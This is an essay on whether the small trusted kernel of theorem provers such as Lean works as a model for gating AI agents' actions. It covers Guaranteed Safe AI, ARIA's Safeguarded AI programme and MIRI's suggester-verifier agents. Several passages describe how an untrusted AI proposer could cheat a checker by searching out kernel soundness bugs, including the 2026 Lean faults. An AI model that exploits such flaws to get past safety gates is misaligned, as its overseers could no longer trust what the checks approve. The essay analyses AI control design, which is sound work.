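# Where the small trusted kernel of theorem provers fails as a model for gating AI agents

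## How a small kernel lets a theorem prover accept untrusted proofs

A proof assistant, or interactive theorem prover, is a program for writing mathematics in a formal language and checking it. The user states a theorem and supplies a proof, and the program checks that each step follows by the rules of its logic. Mathematicians use proof assistants for arguments too long or delicate for human referees, and engineers use them to prove that software works as intended. The best-known ones include Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in the early 2010s, Rocq (called Coq until 2025), Isabelle, and the HOL family of provers.

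In these theorem provers, a large and ever-changing body of code helps people find proofs, but only a small program, the kernel, decides what counts as a theorem. If the kernel works, a mistake anywhere else can waste somebody's time but cannot produce a false theorem, whether the proof came from a professor, a student or a language model. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* describes a recent example, in which dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean code that prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a human effort to formalise the same theorem, compiled the code himself and did not have to judge how careful the agents had been.

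Several research groups want to control AI agents in the same way. An untrusted system, the proposer, would suggest an action along with a certificate, which is data that lets a checker confirm a stated property, here that the action is safe. A trusted component, the gate, would allow the action only if the certificate passed the check. How much of the theorem prover's guarantee carries over to agents depends on what produces that guarantee.

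### Theorems as a protected type

In 1972 Robin Milner built a prover at Stanford for the Logic for Computable Functions (LCF), a formalism for reasoning about small functional programs. It kept every proof in memory, which long proofs used up. Users could not easily extend its fixed list of proof commands. Lawrence Paulson, the creator of Isabelle, points out in *50 years of proof assistants* that this first LCF was not yet an "LCF-style" prover. The LCF-style architecture arrived with its successor, which Michael Gordon, Milner and Christopher Wadsworth described in their book *Edinburgh LCF* (1979).

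Milner's group borrowed the abstract data type from programming languages. It is a type whose inner representation only one module of a program can see. Other code can hold values of the type and pass them around, but it must call a function the module exports to make a new one. In Edinburgh LCF, the protected type is `thm`, the type of theorems, and the exported functions are the axioms and inference rules of the logic. The group designed a programming language, ML, whose type system enforces the protection.

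A toy kernel with three rules is enough to see it work. Write Γ ⊢ A for "A follows from the assumptions in Γ".

```
assume A         gives  A ⊢ A
left t           from   Γ ⊢ A ∧ B   gives  Γ ⊢ A
discharge A t    from   Γ ⊢ B       gives  Γ without A ⊢ A → B
```

The three-line derivation below proves that "p and q" implies p. The right-hand column shows the theorem the kernel returns at each line.

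```
t1 = assume (p ∧ q)          p ∧ q ⊢ p ∧ q
t2 = left t1                 p ∧ q ⊢ p
t3 = discharge (p ∧ q) t2    ⊢ (p ∧ q) → p
```

Every line calls the kernel. On line two, the code for `left` checks that the outermost connective in the conclusion of `t1` is "and", then returns a new theorem that has the same assumption but only the left half of the conclusion. Line three moves the assumption into the statement, leaving a theorem with no assumptions.

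Now suppose the author of the proof confuses "and" with "or".

```
u1 = assume (p ∨ q)          p ∨ q ⊢ p ∨ q
u2 = left u1                 error: conclusion is not of the form A ∧ B
```

The first call succeeds because any formula follows from itself. The second returns an error instead of a theorem, because it is given "or" where the rule requires "and". So `u2` is never created, and neither is the false theorem that "p or q" implies p. If the author tries to skip the rules and write a `thm` containing the false statement by hand, the program does not compile, because code outside the kernel cannot access the inside of a `thm`.

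The guarantee follows by induction. The axioms are true, each rule returns a true theorem when given true theorems, and no other code can make a theorem. Every value of type `thm` is therefore true, however the program produced it. This property is called soundness. A sound checker accepts nothing false in its formal system.

Users rarely prove anything substantial by calling rules one at a time. They work backwards from the goal with tactics. A tactic takes a goal and returns simpler subgoals, along with a function that should turn theorems for the subgoals into a theorem for the goal. Given (p ∧ q) → p, one tactic returns the subgoal p under the assumption p ∧ q, and its function calls `discharge`. A tactic can contain any code, including a heuristic, a call to an outside solver or a language model, and many tactics are wrong. If a faulty tactic returns subgoals that do not suffice for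 the goal, its function either fails when it calls the kernel or returns a different theorem from the one the user wanted. Comparing that theorem with the goal reveals the mismatch. The function cannot return a false theorem, because it can build theorems only with the kernel's rules. Users can therefore extend an LCF-style prover with their own code, which "does not compromise correctness" (Paulson, 2017).

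The design also solved the memory problem. Once `t3` exists, the program can discard `t1` and `t2`, because the type of `t3` is the evidence that it was derived. In the designers' words, this "releases us from the need to preserve whole proofs".

### Proofs that a stranger can recheck

LCF discards proofs and keeps each theorem as a value inside a running program. Anyone who wants to confirm the theorem a year later has only the script that produced it and has to run the whole prover again. Confidence in `t3` depends on the process that made it, which includes the kernel, the ML compiler and the machine's memory.

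The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who started the Automath project in the late 1960s, had instead kept the proofs. *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* (Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk, 2005) discusses the de Bruijn criterion, which a prover meets if it outputs proofs that a small independent program can check. Someone who distrusts the prover can then write their own checker.

Lean works like this. It stores the proof of the toy theorem as a term in its own language:

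```
fun h : p ∧ q => h.left
```

The term is a function that takes a proof `h` of "p and q" and returns its left half. A checker computes the term's type, p ∧ q → p, and compares it with the statement. If "and" were replaced with "or", the computation would fail, because a proof of "p or q" has no left half. The reasoning is the same as in the LCF derivation, but it now exists as data. It can be saved to disk and kept after the program that wrote it is gone, and a second program, written by other people in another language, can check it again. This takes storage space and the time to repeat the check.

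One of de Moura's design aims for Lean was a minimal kernel for which other people could easily write independent checkers. Slides from a June 2026 talk (Lean, 2026) list nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean itself, beside the official C++ kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) counts 36 checkers by December in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test bench hosted by Lean. The Arena ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid proofs they reject, and then by speed. This order makes sense because accepting an invalid proof ruins the guarantee, while rejecting a valid one only creates extra work.

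In security engineering, the trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. For an LCF theorem, it consists of the kernel, the compiler and runtime beneath it, the operating system and the hardware. For a stored proof, it consists of whichever checker one runs and the same layers beneath that checker. In both cases, the logic must also be consistent, and somebody must have read the statement correctly. The tactics, search code and proposer are outside the base. Kernels vary considerably in size. The kernel of HOL Light, one of the HOL provers, is a few hundred lines long, while kernels for richer logics such as Lean's and Rocq's run to many thousands.

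### Four features that make the proposer's reliability irrelevant

Write S for the statement, π for a proposed proof and C for the checker. Soundness then amounts to this:

> For every π: if C(S, π) accepts, then S is a theorem.

The guarantee holds for every π, regardless of where π came from. A proposer that is right once in ten thousand attempts, or one that is actively trying to cheat, affects how long one waits for a proof but not whether an accepted statement is true. Four features of mathematics make it possible to build such a checker and rely on it.

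**Closed formal semantics.** Whether S is a theorem depends only on S, the axioms and the rules, all of which the checker has. No measurement is relevant, and nothing that happens between writing the proof and checking it can make a theorem false. The toy theorem holds whatever p and q stand for. The right-hand side of the soundness condition, "S is a theorem", is therefore a fact about symbols, and a program that handles only symbols can fully establish it.

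A kernel can accept proofs from an untrusted source partly because its checking is fast and exact. Finding a proof can take centuries, but checking a written one only requires going through its steps, though very large proofs strain this, which matters later for safety certificates. Fast checking makes it practical to use a proposer that fails nearly all the time. Exactness matters because even a small error rate adds up over many attempts. If a checker accepted bad proofs at random, once in a million tries, a referee who reads ten papers a year could live with that, but a machine that submitted a million bad proofs would have a chance of 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%, of getting at least one accepted. An exact checker would reject all of them, however many the machine submitted.

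A rejected proof has no side effects. When step `u2` failed, for example, it raised an error and changed nothing. The proposer can therefore fail any number of times, and the checker can take a week to check a proof, because nothing happens in the meantime.

Lean's developers have to work to keep untrusted proofs safe to accept. A Lean source file can contain metaprograms, code that runs while Lean processes the file, and hostile metaprograms can interfere with the process that checks the proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, therefore recommends exporting the finished proof as plain data and giving that to separate checkers. In a January 2026 discussion (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026), he described the Arena as a "nice safe walled garden" where the only worry is whether a text file holds a good proof or a bad one.

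**The statement must be fixed before the search.** The kernel's verdict applies only to the statement S. If the proposer can choose S afterwards, or change a definition S depends on without anyone noticing, it can deliver a valid proof of something nobody wanted. Violeta Hernández, writing in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), distinguished tricks that make Lean accept a contradiction from cases where "the theorem statement being claimed isn't even the correct one". Even a perfect kernel does not protect against a wrong statement, so Lean users have a separate tool called comparator. A person writes the theorem in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, the standard library of formal mathematics, and comparator checks that the untrusted code proves exactly that theorem from the standard axioms. The package index Reservoir lists an example, a formalisation about an Erdős problem on distances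 between points. Somebody still has to read the file and judge whether it states what mathematicians mean, which is feasible because statements are short. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, even when its proof runs to 13 million lines.

### How well real kernels hold up

The account so far assumes a perfect checker, but kernels are programs with bugs. One bug can be enough to let a kernel accept a proof of any statement. Logicians write False for a statement that a consistent system cannot prove, and every other statement follows from False in a step or two. People who look for faults in a kernel therefore try to get it to accept a proof of False.

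Rocq has the best-documented record of soundness bugs. In *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues put the rate at about one critical bug a year. Paulson admits in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and that for all he knows a monstrous new one could turn up tomorrow.

In March 2026, a search with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of False in Rocq, about as many as had previously been found over several years, and none in Lean's official kernel. By the end of that summer, a proof of False had been found in Lean's kernel too.

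The first fault to surface was mild. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and version 4.32.1 fixed it on 22 July. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program has more direct ways to cheat anyway.

A worse failure followed three days later. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Nobody has proved it in nearly a century of trying. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof that he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted the disproof, but it was wrong. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug, and the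 developers pushed a fix within the hour. Their account, excerpted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, attributes the bug to a missing check on nested inductive types. These are data types that contain collections of themselves, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. The developers class the bug as a mistake in the implementation, not a flaw in Lean's logic. According to the release notes for version 4.32.2, which contains the fix, Comparator did not protect against the bug (Lean, 2026).

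Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, using the company's internal models, reported three more faults in August. The fixes shipped in version 4.33.1, and the notes for version 4.34.0, which Lean (2026) released on 14 September, list them again along with extra defensive checks. Two of the faults were in the kernel itself, and the third was in the underlying runtime code that counts references to each object in memory. Version 4.34.0 also rejects older versions of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in them could make Lean produce unsound results in corner cases. The trusted computing base therefore includes reference counting and multiplication routines, which textbook accounts of a logical kernel do not mention.

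| Fixed in | Class of fault | Independent checkers |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 (22 July) | Missing guard in the kernel, usable only from inside the same process | Checking through comparator was safe |
| 4.32.2 (28 July) | Missing check on nested inductive types | lean4lean had the same fault; nanoda did not, but an older version had a different one that the same proof used |
| 4.33.1 (21 August) | Caching of equality tests | nanoda rejected both false proofs built on it |
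| 4.33.1 (21 August) | Test of whether an expression is a proposition | nanoda accepted the false proof; the developers believe lean4lean would not |
| 4.33.1 (21 August) | Reference counting in the runtime | nanoda, which does not use Lean's runtime, was safe |

Lean's developers respond to this record by using several checkers and repairing faults quickly. According to the June slides, disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither kernel would catch alone. The popular version of this argument, in the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, is that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be present in another.

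Lean and the version of nanoda that accepted the Collatz disproof had unrelated faults, but Kumar's proof triggered both. If each of two checkers accepted one bad proof in a million, independently and at random, both would accept the same bad proof once in 10¹² tries. That estimate doesn't apply to a proposer that searches for faults, because it doesn't draw proofs at random. It needs one open fault in each checker at the same time and a proof that reaches both, and the notes for 4.32.2 acknowledge that the Collatz bug lent itself to such combinations.

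Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda fault, and its maintainer had fixed it, about a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report. If it had, the public fix gave it one of the two bugs it needed to fool both checkers. Breitner offers a simpler guess, that models strong enough to find such bugs had just become available.

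The checkers were also less independent than their names and programming languages suggest. Lean4lean's treatment of inductive types was ported from the official kernel, and the fault came with it. In August, nanoda accepted one of Selsam's false proofs outright, according to the Lean (2026) notes for version 4.33.1. Four of the faults in the table did not depend on running inside the kernel's own process, and two of those four led to false proofs that some version of nanoda accepted.

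Still, the developers reasonably conclude that independent checking works as long as people keep every checker current, since an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the Collatz disproof. Cheating is harder when it takes two holes instead of one, but this is a weaker guarantee than one that holds "for every π". It depends on how hard bad proofs are to find, and therefore on how capable the proposer is, which the design was supposed to make irrelevant.

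Quick repair also depends on someone noticing the fault. The Collatz fix took an hour from when Gopinathan filed his report, but nobody can say how long the fault would have gone unnoticed if it had first supported a dull lemma instead of a sensational disproof. In mathematics the delay does little harm, because the lack of side effects that makes the proposer's failures harmless mostly holds for a false theorem in a library too. The proofs are also on disk, so after a fix anyone can recheck them all with the corrected kernel and discard those that fail.

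By late 2026 the people who check Lean proofs had accepted most of this. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which he had found with Claude's help and which is far too long for any person to read. Eight days earlier Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof said to have passed Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* summarises them. Only the fourth, whether the code exploits a flaw in Lean, is about the kernel. The other three are whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, and whether it proves exactly that statement.

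The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared a day after the proof and answers all four questions in the proof's favour. They took the statement from Mathlib, where experts had already vetted it, and used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proves that statement and no other. They exported the proof as inert data, so that malicious code in the source could not interfere, and checked it with the official kernel and several independent checkers. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) provides the exported file so that anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks, in keeping with the de Bruijn criterion.

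Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs of soundness relative to set theory. Breitner, who wrote con-leche after the summer's bugs, regards such verified checkers as the real fix. He has seen no AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug without being asked to, so he calls that worry theoretical so far.

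## How guaranteed-safe AI turns the proof checker into a gate on actions

A kernel checks whether a statement follows from axioms. To use such a checker to gate an AI agent's actions, someone must first turn "this action is safe" into a statement of that kind. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general way to do this, starting from the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. Tests can find failures but cannot show that none remain, so the paper argues for something closer to a proof.

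"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes a design with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions change its surroundings. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can audit. The AI's outputs reach the world only if the verifier approves them. The paper calls this check a "gate".

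### A gate on a water tank

Suppose an AI agent controls the inlet of a tank that contains 90 litres and must not exceed 100. The agent proposes to add u litres. A disturbance, such as rain, then adds an unpredictable amount of up to 2 litres. The gate must allow for the worst case, so it accepts u only if 90 + u + 2 ≤ 100, which limits the agent to adding 8 litres.

If the agent proposes exactly 8, the certificate is a one-line calculation. Write w for the disturbance.

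```
World model:     next level = 90 + u + w,  where 0 ≤ w ≤ 2
Specification:   next level ≤ 100
Certificate:     90 + 8 + w  ≤  90 + 8 + 2  =  100
```

The gate checks the arithmetic and opens the valve. If the agent proposes 9 litres, no valid certificate exists, because 2 litres of rain would bring the tank to 101. The gate blocks the action, even though 9 litres would do no harm on a dry day. In a case this simple, the gate could compute the limit itself. Certificates become useful when a safe action is hard to find but easy to check, which may be true of balancing a power grid.

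In the notation used earlier for the toy kernel, the gate checks this line:

> next level = 90 + 8 + w, 0 ≤ w ≤ 2 ⊢ next level ≤ 100

The world model is one of the assumptions on the left. A kernel could check the line as reliably as it checks any theorem. But it would still accept the line if a storm could in fact add 5 litres, because checking a proof does not involve comparing its assumptions with the real tank.

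| Tank | Theorem prover |
|---|---|
| Agent that proposes u | Author of the proof, human or AI |
| Limit of 100 litres | Conclusion of the theorem |
| Reading of 90 litres, and the rule that w is between 0 and 2 | Assumptions of the theorem |
| Calculation for u = 8 | Proof |
| Program that checks the calculation | Kernel |
| Opening the valve | None; accepting a theorem changes nothing outside the library |

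The soundness condition for a kernel was that, for every proof, acceptance implies that the statement is a theorem. The gate's version has one more clause:

> For every action u and certificate c, if the gate accepts (u, c), then every outcome *that the world model allows* after u meets the specification.

The condition still contains the words "for every", so the agent's honesty still makes no difference to it. The added clause is needed because the condition is now about a physical tank. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this need in their definition, which requires the world model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate them. Engineers call a model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more, a sound overapproximation. The bound of 2 litres is a sound overapproximation if it never rains harder than that.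 A later section covers whether anyone can build such models for complicated surroundings.

The paper's formal definition is more general than the tank rule. It treats the agent as a policy, which picks an action from everything observed and done so far. The world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification gives each pairing of policy and model a score between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates that score. A system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls within a permitted range.

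A model that returns a set of distributions can leave open what nobody knows. For the tank, the set contains every possible distribution of rain between 0 and 2 litres, including one under which exactly 2 litres always fall. An action's score is the lowest probability, across the set, that the tank stays within its limit. Adding 8 litres scores 1, but adding 9 scores 0 because the tank is certain to overflow if 2 litres always fall. No action scores between 0 and 1, so requiring a score of at least 0.999 brings back the rule u ≤ 8, just as requiring 1 does. The gate can allow a small risk only if the model limits how likely heavy rain is. If engineers knew that the chance of more than 1 litre was at most one in a thousand, adding 9 litres would score 0.999.

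### What the design takes from provers

Guaranteed-safe AI mainly borrows from theorem provers the idea that nobody has to trust the search that produces a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues say their approach does not depend on how developers built the AI system, and that the guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret the system. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already made the point more directly in *Provably safe systems*, where they say people can check a safety proof whether or not the AI that wrote it is aligned with their goals. In their summary, AI may write the code and the proof, "but not the proof-checker".

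They also expect the checker to stay small. Their example is a 300-line Python verifier for Metamath, a proof system with very simple rules. It runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. People would need to understand only the specifications and this program. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* repeats the estimate of a few hundred lines.

The figure is accurate for the logic, but a gate depends on more than the logic. A 300-line program can confirm that the tank calculation is correct, but it needs a sensor to supply the water level and has no control over the valve. Even for the logic alone, Tegmark and Omohundro go too far when they write that the most powerful AI cannot fake safety by proving an incorrect theorem. That is true of a perfect checker, but Lean's kernel accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. A Metamath verifier is far smaller and may have no such fault,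 but their claim would still depend on the verifier being correct.

The third feature borrowed from proof checkers is that strangers can audit the result, as they can audit a proof that meets the de Bruijn criterion. Dalrymple and colleagues want companies or governments that distrust each other to use safety certificates in this way. They compare this with nuclear treaties, which countries could ratify partly because each could verify what the others were doing. They also hope that once people have agreed on a specification and built the tools, checking each new AI system against it will cost much less than running a new round of tests.

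An auditor of an AI system needs separate evidence that a certificate belongs to this machine and that nobody has altered the machine since it was certified. An auditor of a theorem doesn't have this problem, because the exported file for a Lean proof contains the theorem itself. A certificate for the tank refers to a pump and a valve outside the certificate, and a valid certificate for one tank proves nothing about another that looks the same on paper.

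### How strict each component can be

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The numbers are not comparable between columns. Fuzzing, in the last column, means automatically generating inputs to find one that makes the system fail.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
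| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Judgement of a pool of people | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Tests with randomised details |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical law | Formal logic with neural networks standing for human concepts | Fuzzing from outside |
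| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by people | Fuzzing that also uses internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same, combined with fuzzing of internal states |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
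| 9 | | | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including proofs that it is zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A kernel corresponds to verifier level 9. It can check a proof that failure is impossible or a proof that the probability of failure is below one in a thousand, and the checking is equally exact in both cases. Level 10 also requires that people can read the proof, a requirement that provers were designed to do without. Nobody can read the 13 million lines behind Fermat's Last Theorem, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says in a footnote that level 9 is enough for formal proofs.

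Levels 1 to 5 search for counterexamples in various ways, much as mathematicians have tested the Collatz conjecture on enormous numbers of cases without proving it. At levels 6 and 7, the estimate approaches the truth given unlimited computing time, but it may still be wrong when the gate has to decide. The authors say that strong guarantees need level 8, 9 or 10, though their formal definition of guaranteed safe AI also admits guarantees that hold only in the limit. A gate built on such an estimate would lose the "for every" in the soundness condition, because a proposer could look for inputs that the sampling had not yet reached.

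In the world-model column, only level 5 resembles mathematics. The toy theorem that "p and q" implies p holds whatever p and q stand for, so it needs no model of the world. Hardly any statement about a physical action holds that generally. A pipe could burst above a tank and make it overflow, so "the tank will not overflow" is not true in all possible worlds.

People write theorem statements by hand in a formal language, as they do specifications at levels 3 and 6. At level 4, a neural network might instead classify which physical states count as "harm". A checker can still treat the network as a fixed mathematical function, but nobody can read the specification and see what it forbids.

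A system can be strict in one column and lax in another. The tank's certificate fits on one line, so it gets the highest verifier level, and it would get that level even if the figure of 2 litres were a guess.

The paper's eight worked examples vary just as much. In one, an AI translates a program from C to Rust. The specification requires the two programs to behave identically and the Rust version to be free of certain security flaws, and the world model consists of limits on the program's inputs and on what an attacker can do. This task is close to ordinary theorem proving. In another example, an AI proposes ways to stabilise the climate, and the world model has to describe how the climate would respond.

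### Watching the world after the gate opens

Because the guarantee depends on the model, Dalrymple and colleagues add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens while the system runs. If adding 8 litres raises the tank's level by 11, the disturbance was 3 litres and the model is wrong. The monitor can then stop the agent before it acts on another certificate that relies on the same mistake. But the tank is already at 101 litres, so the warning comes too late to stop the action that revealed the error.

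Stopping the agent is not always safe either. The guaranteed-safe AI proposal gives the example of a self-driving car, where switching off the controller in traffic would be dangerous. It therefore includes a trusted backup system that can bring the car to a safe state. It also suggests approving the AI for a limited period, after which the AI must pass the check again or hand over control. A shorter period leaves less to prove, but the system may be in a bad position when it ends. If the gate allows 8 litres into the tank and 2 litres of rain follow, the tank is exactly full. Any more rain will then overflow it even if the agent adds nothing, so a second step is safe only if the tank has a drain.

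A theorem prover has no equivalent of the monitor, because a theorem's truth does not depend on measurements. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the researchers drafted the 2024 paper and turned down co-authorship, sees the monitor as a sign that the guarantee is weak. In a comment on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), he calls monitoring an excellent idea that "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee".

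That objection is unfair to the design as stated. The claim is that the tank will not overflow if the rain stays under 2 litres, and it makes sense to measure the rain. But the objection counts against the name, because people who hear "guaranteed safe" will usually take it to mean that the tank will not overflow.

### From "the only path" to a smaller claim

Tegmark and Omohundro make a much larger claim for the approach, which their paper's subtitle calls the only path to controllable AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most kinds of work). They propose gates throughout the physical economy in the form of "provable contracts", secure hardware that checks a proof before it lets a device act. To stop terrorists from using AI to make and release a virus, for instance, data-centre chips would not run uncertified programs, and DNA synthesisers and drones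 would not operate without a proof of safety.

They go further than gating what an untrusted AI does. In the future they describe, the only AGI deployed is proof-carrying code, George Necula's 1990s term for software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Neural networks would discover the algorithms, and other tools would extract them and rewrite them as ordinary programs that people can verify. A gate on actions doesn't need this step because it can leave the neural network as it is.

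They support the word "only" with Gödel's completeness theorem. Under this theorem, any statement that is true in every mathematical structure where a set of axioms holds can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and that a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it.

The inference fails when it moves from mathematical structures to the real machine. If the engineers have never established a limit on the rain, they can't prove that adding 5 litres is safe, and their axioms have a model in which 6 litres fall and the tank overflows. But the actual tank may stand under a roof, where this can't happen. A missing proof shows a gap in what the engineers have established, which is a good reason to be careful with a powerful adversary around. It doesn't show that the system is unsafe or that no other method could make it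 safe. The theorem also puts no limit on the length of a proof, so every proof that a safe system is safe might be too long for any computer to find or check.

Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, makes a more limited case for the approach in her 2025 reply to critics. She says it suits fields that scientists understand well and in which small errors do not grow chaotically, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She does not expect it to produce safe chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. She intends it for AI systems that are too dangerous for people to interact with directly, but not so capable that they could discover new physics just by thinking. She does not promise complete safety or claim to solve alignment.

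In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that an AI for biochemical design would not synthesise anything unless it was provably safe for humans. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro says that they were not proposing an automatic system to decide which DNA sequences are safe. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the gate would stop the synthesis machine from making anything else. A small program can easily and exactly check whether a sequence is on the list. The board would have to answer the hard question of what a molecule does inside a human body, which the 2023 claim had left to the proof.

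Ammann is more ambitious here. She thinks a model could show that a virus can't infect people by checking every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells. The model would err on the side of caution and also block some useful gene therapies. She admits that the larger system of biological defences she would build on this is beyond current capabilities.

Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but near-future AI in general to argue that it is important, though he concedes that different people often make the two arguments. His complaint fits the move from the 2023 paper to the 2025 one. A list of permitted DNA sequences is feasible and worth having, but it is not evidence that AGI can be controlled with guarantees. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could together provide broad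 protection, particularly if they secure the software that infrastructure runs on. That is plausible, though it makes the gate one safety measure among several.

### How ARIA's programme moved towards verified software

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest attempt to build such a gate to come out of these proposals. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the original goal as a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a given application, such as balancing an electricity grid. The plan was to develop mathematical tools, train AI systems to use them well, and demonstrate the approach in industry.

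ARIA set aside £18 million for the machine-learning part, and its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (25 June 2025), invited organisations to compete for the money. Five months later, shortly before applications closed, ARIA dropped the whole phase. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he had come to think he would probably select nobody. Commercial AI models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire most of the needed skills anyway.

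He proposed instead to broaden the tools and offer them to AI companies as training material. Models would learn to write code with a proof that "a trusted kernel" verifies. The kernel is harder to cheat than a set of test cases because a proof has to cover every case. That is still true after the bugs of summer 2026, but a model trained this way would also be rewarded for any fault it found in the kernel.

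ARIA later cancelled the second round of industrial demonstrations in physical systems. Those demonstrations were meant to show a way to deploy AI with much less risk than giving everyone access to a general-purpose chat model. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. However good its proofs are, a gate can't protect against AI systems that people run without it.

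Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become "less likely". The £18 million has gone to the tools, and the first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the growing threat of AI-assisted hacking, and reports no experiment in which a gate failed. Still, the new focus is on problems much closer to mathematics. Unlike a power grid, a program has an exact meaning, and engineers can take as long as they like to verify it before anyone runs it.

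On its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA now invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A separate team will then attack each verified system. If the proofs are correct, the attackers' best chance is to find an assumption that does not hold.

The 2026 thesis keeps the division of labour from theorem provers, with AI doing the search while the checker "stays small and trusted". It also says that as proofs get larger, the remaining trust shifts to the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to understand and audit. Ammann wants AI to help write those too, by suggesting parts of a model or pointing out cases that its human authors missed. She lists how much the programme can gain from AI as an open question, since that depends on how aligned and reliable the AI systems are. Mathematicians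 can ignore an AI system's alignment and reliability when a kernel checks its proofs, but both matter once the system helps to decide what the proofs should say.

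## Agents that act only on proved suggestions, and the trouble with successors

About a decade before ARIA moved away from its gatekeeper, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, studied a harder version of the same design, in which the gate is part of the agent and the agent tries to replace itself, including the gate.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the basic case in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). Their agent has a goal, G, and reasons in a formal theory, T, which is a set of axioms with the usual rules of logic. It follows one rule:

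> Do b only after finding a proof in T of "if the agent does b, then G holds".

"Tiling" refers to the hope that each version of the agent will pass the same property on to the next, the way a tile pattern repeats across a floor.

Simple actions raise no new difficulty. If G is "the tank stays at or below 100 litres", the agent can use the one-line certificate described earlier to justify adding 8 litres. But the rule also applies when the action is building a machine. If that machine is a smarter version of the agent, the proof has to cover everything the new version will do.

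### A proposer and a checker in one agent

The tiling rule does not specify where the proofs come from. In *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) use a design from theorem provers and split the agent into two programs, a suggester and a verifier. The suggester is sophisticated code that nobody needs to trust. It takes an observation and a default command, and returns its own command with a proof that this command is no worse than the default. The verifier is a simple program that checks the proof.

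```
decide(observation, default):
    command, proof = suggest(observation, default)
    if verify(observation, default, command, proof):
        return command
    else:
        return default
```

They call this a suggester-verifier architecture. Their earlier paper on the logic behind it is *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015). That paper does not use the name, and its example is an operating system.

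The default command serves as the agent's backup controller, like the trusted backup system for the self-driving car. Suggestions are also judged against it, so showing that one is "no worse than the default" guarantees little if the default is bad, such as leaving the tap running. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* calls an agent that merely improves on a fallback policy a "meliorizer", and expects researchers to need something better eventually.

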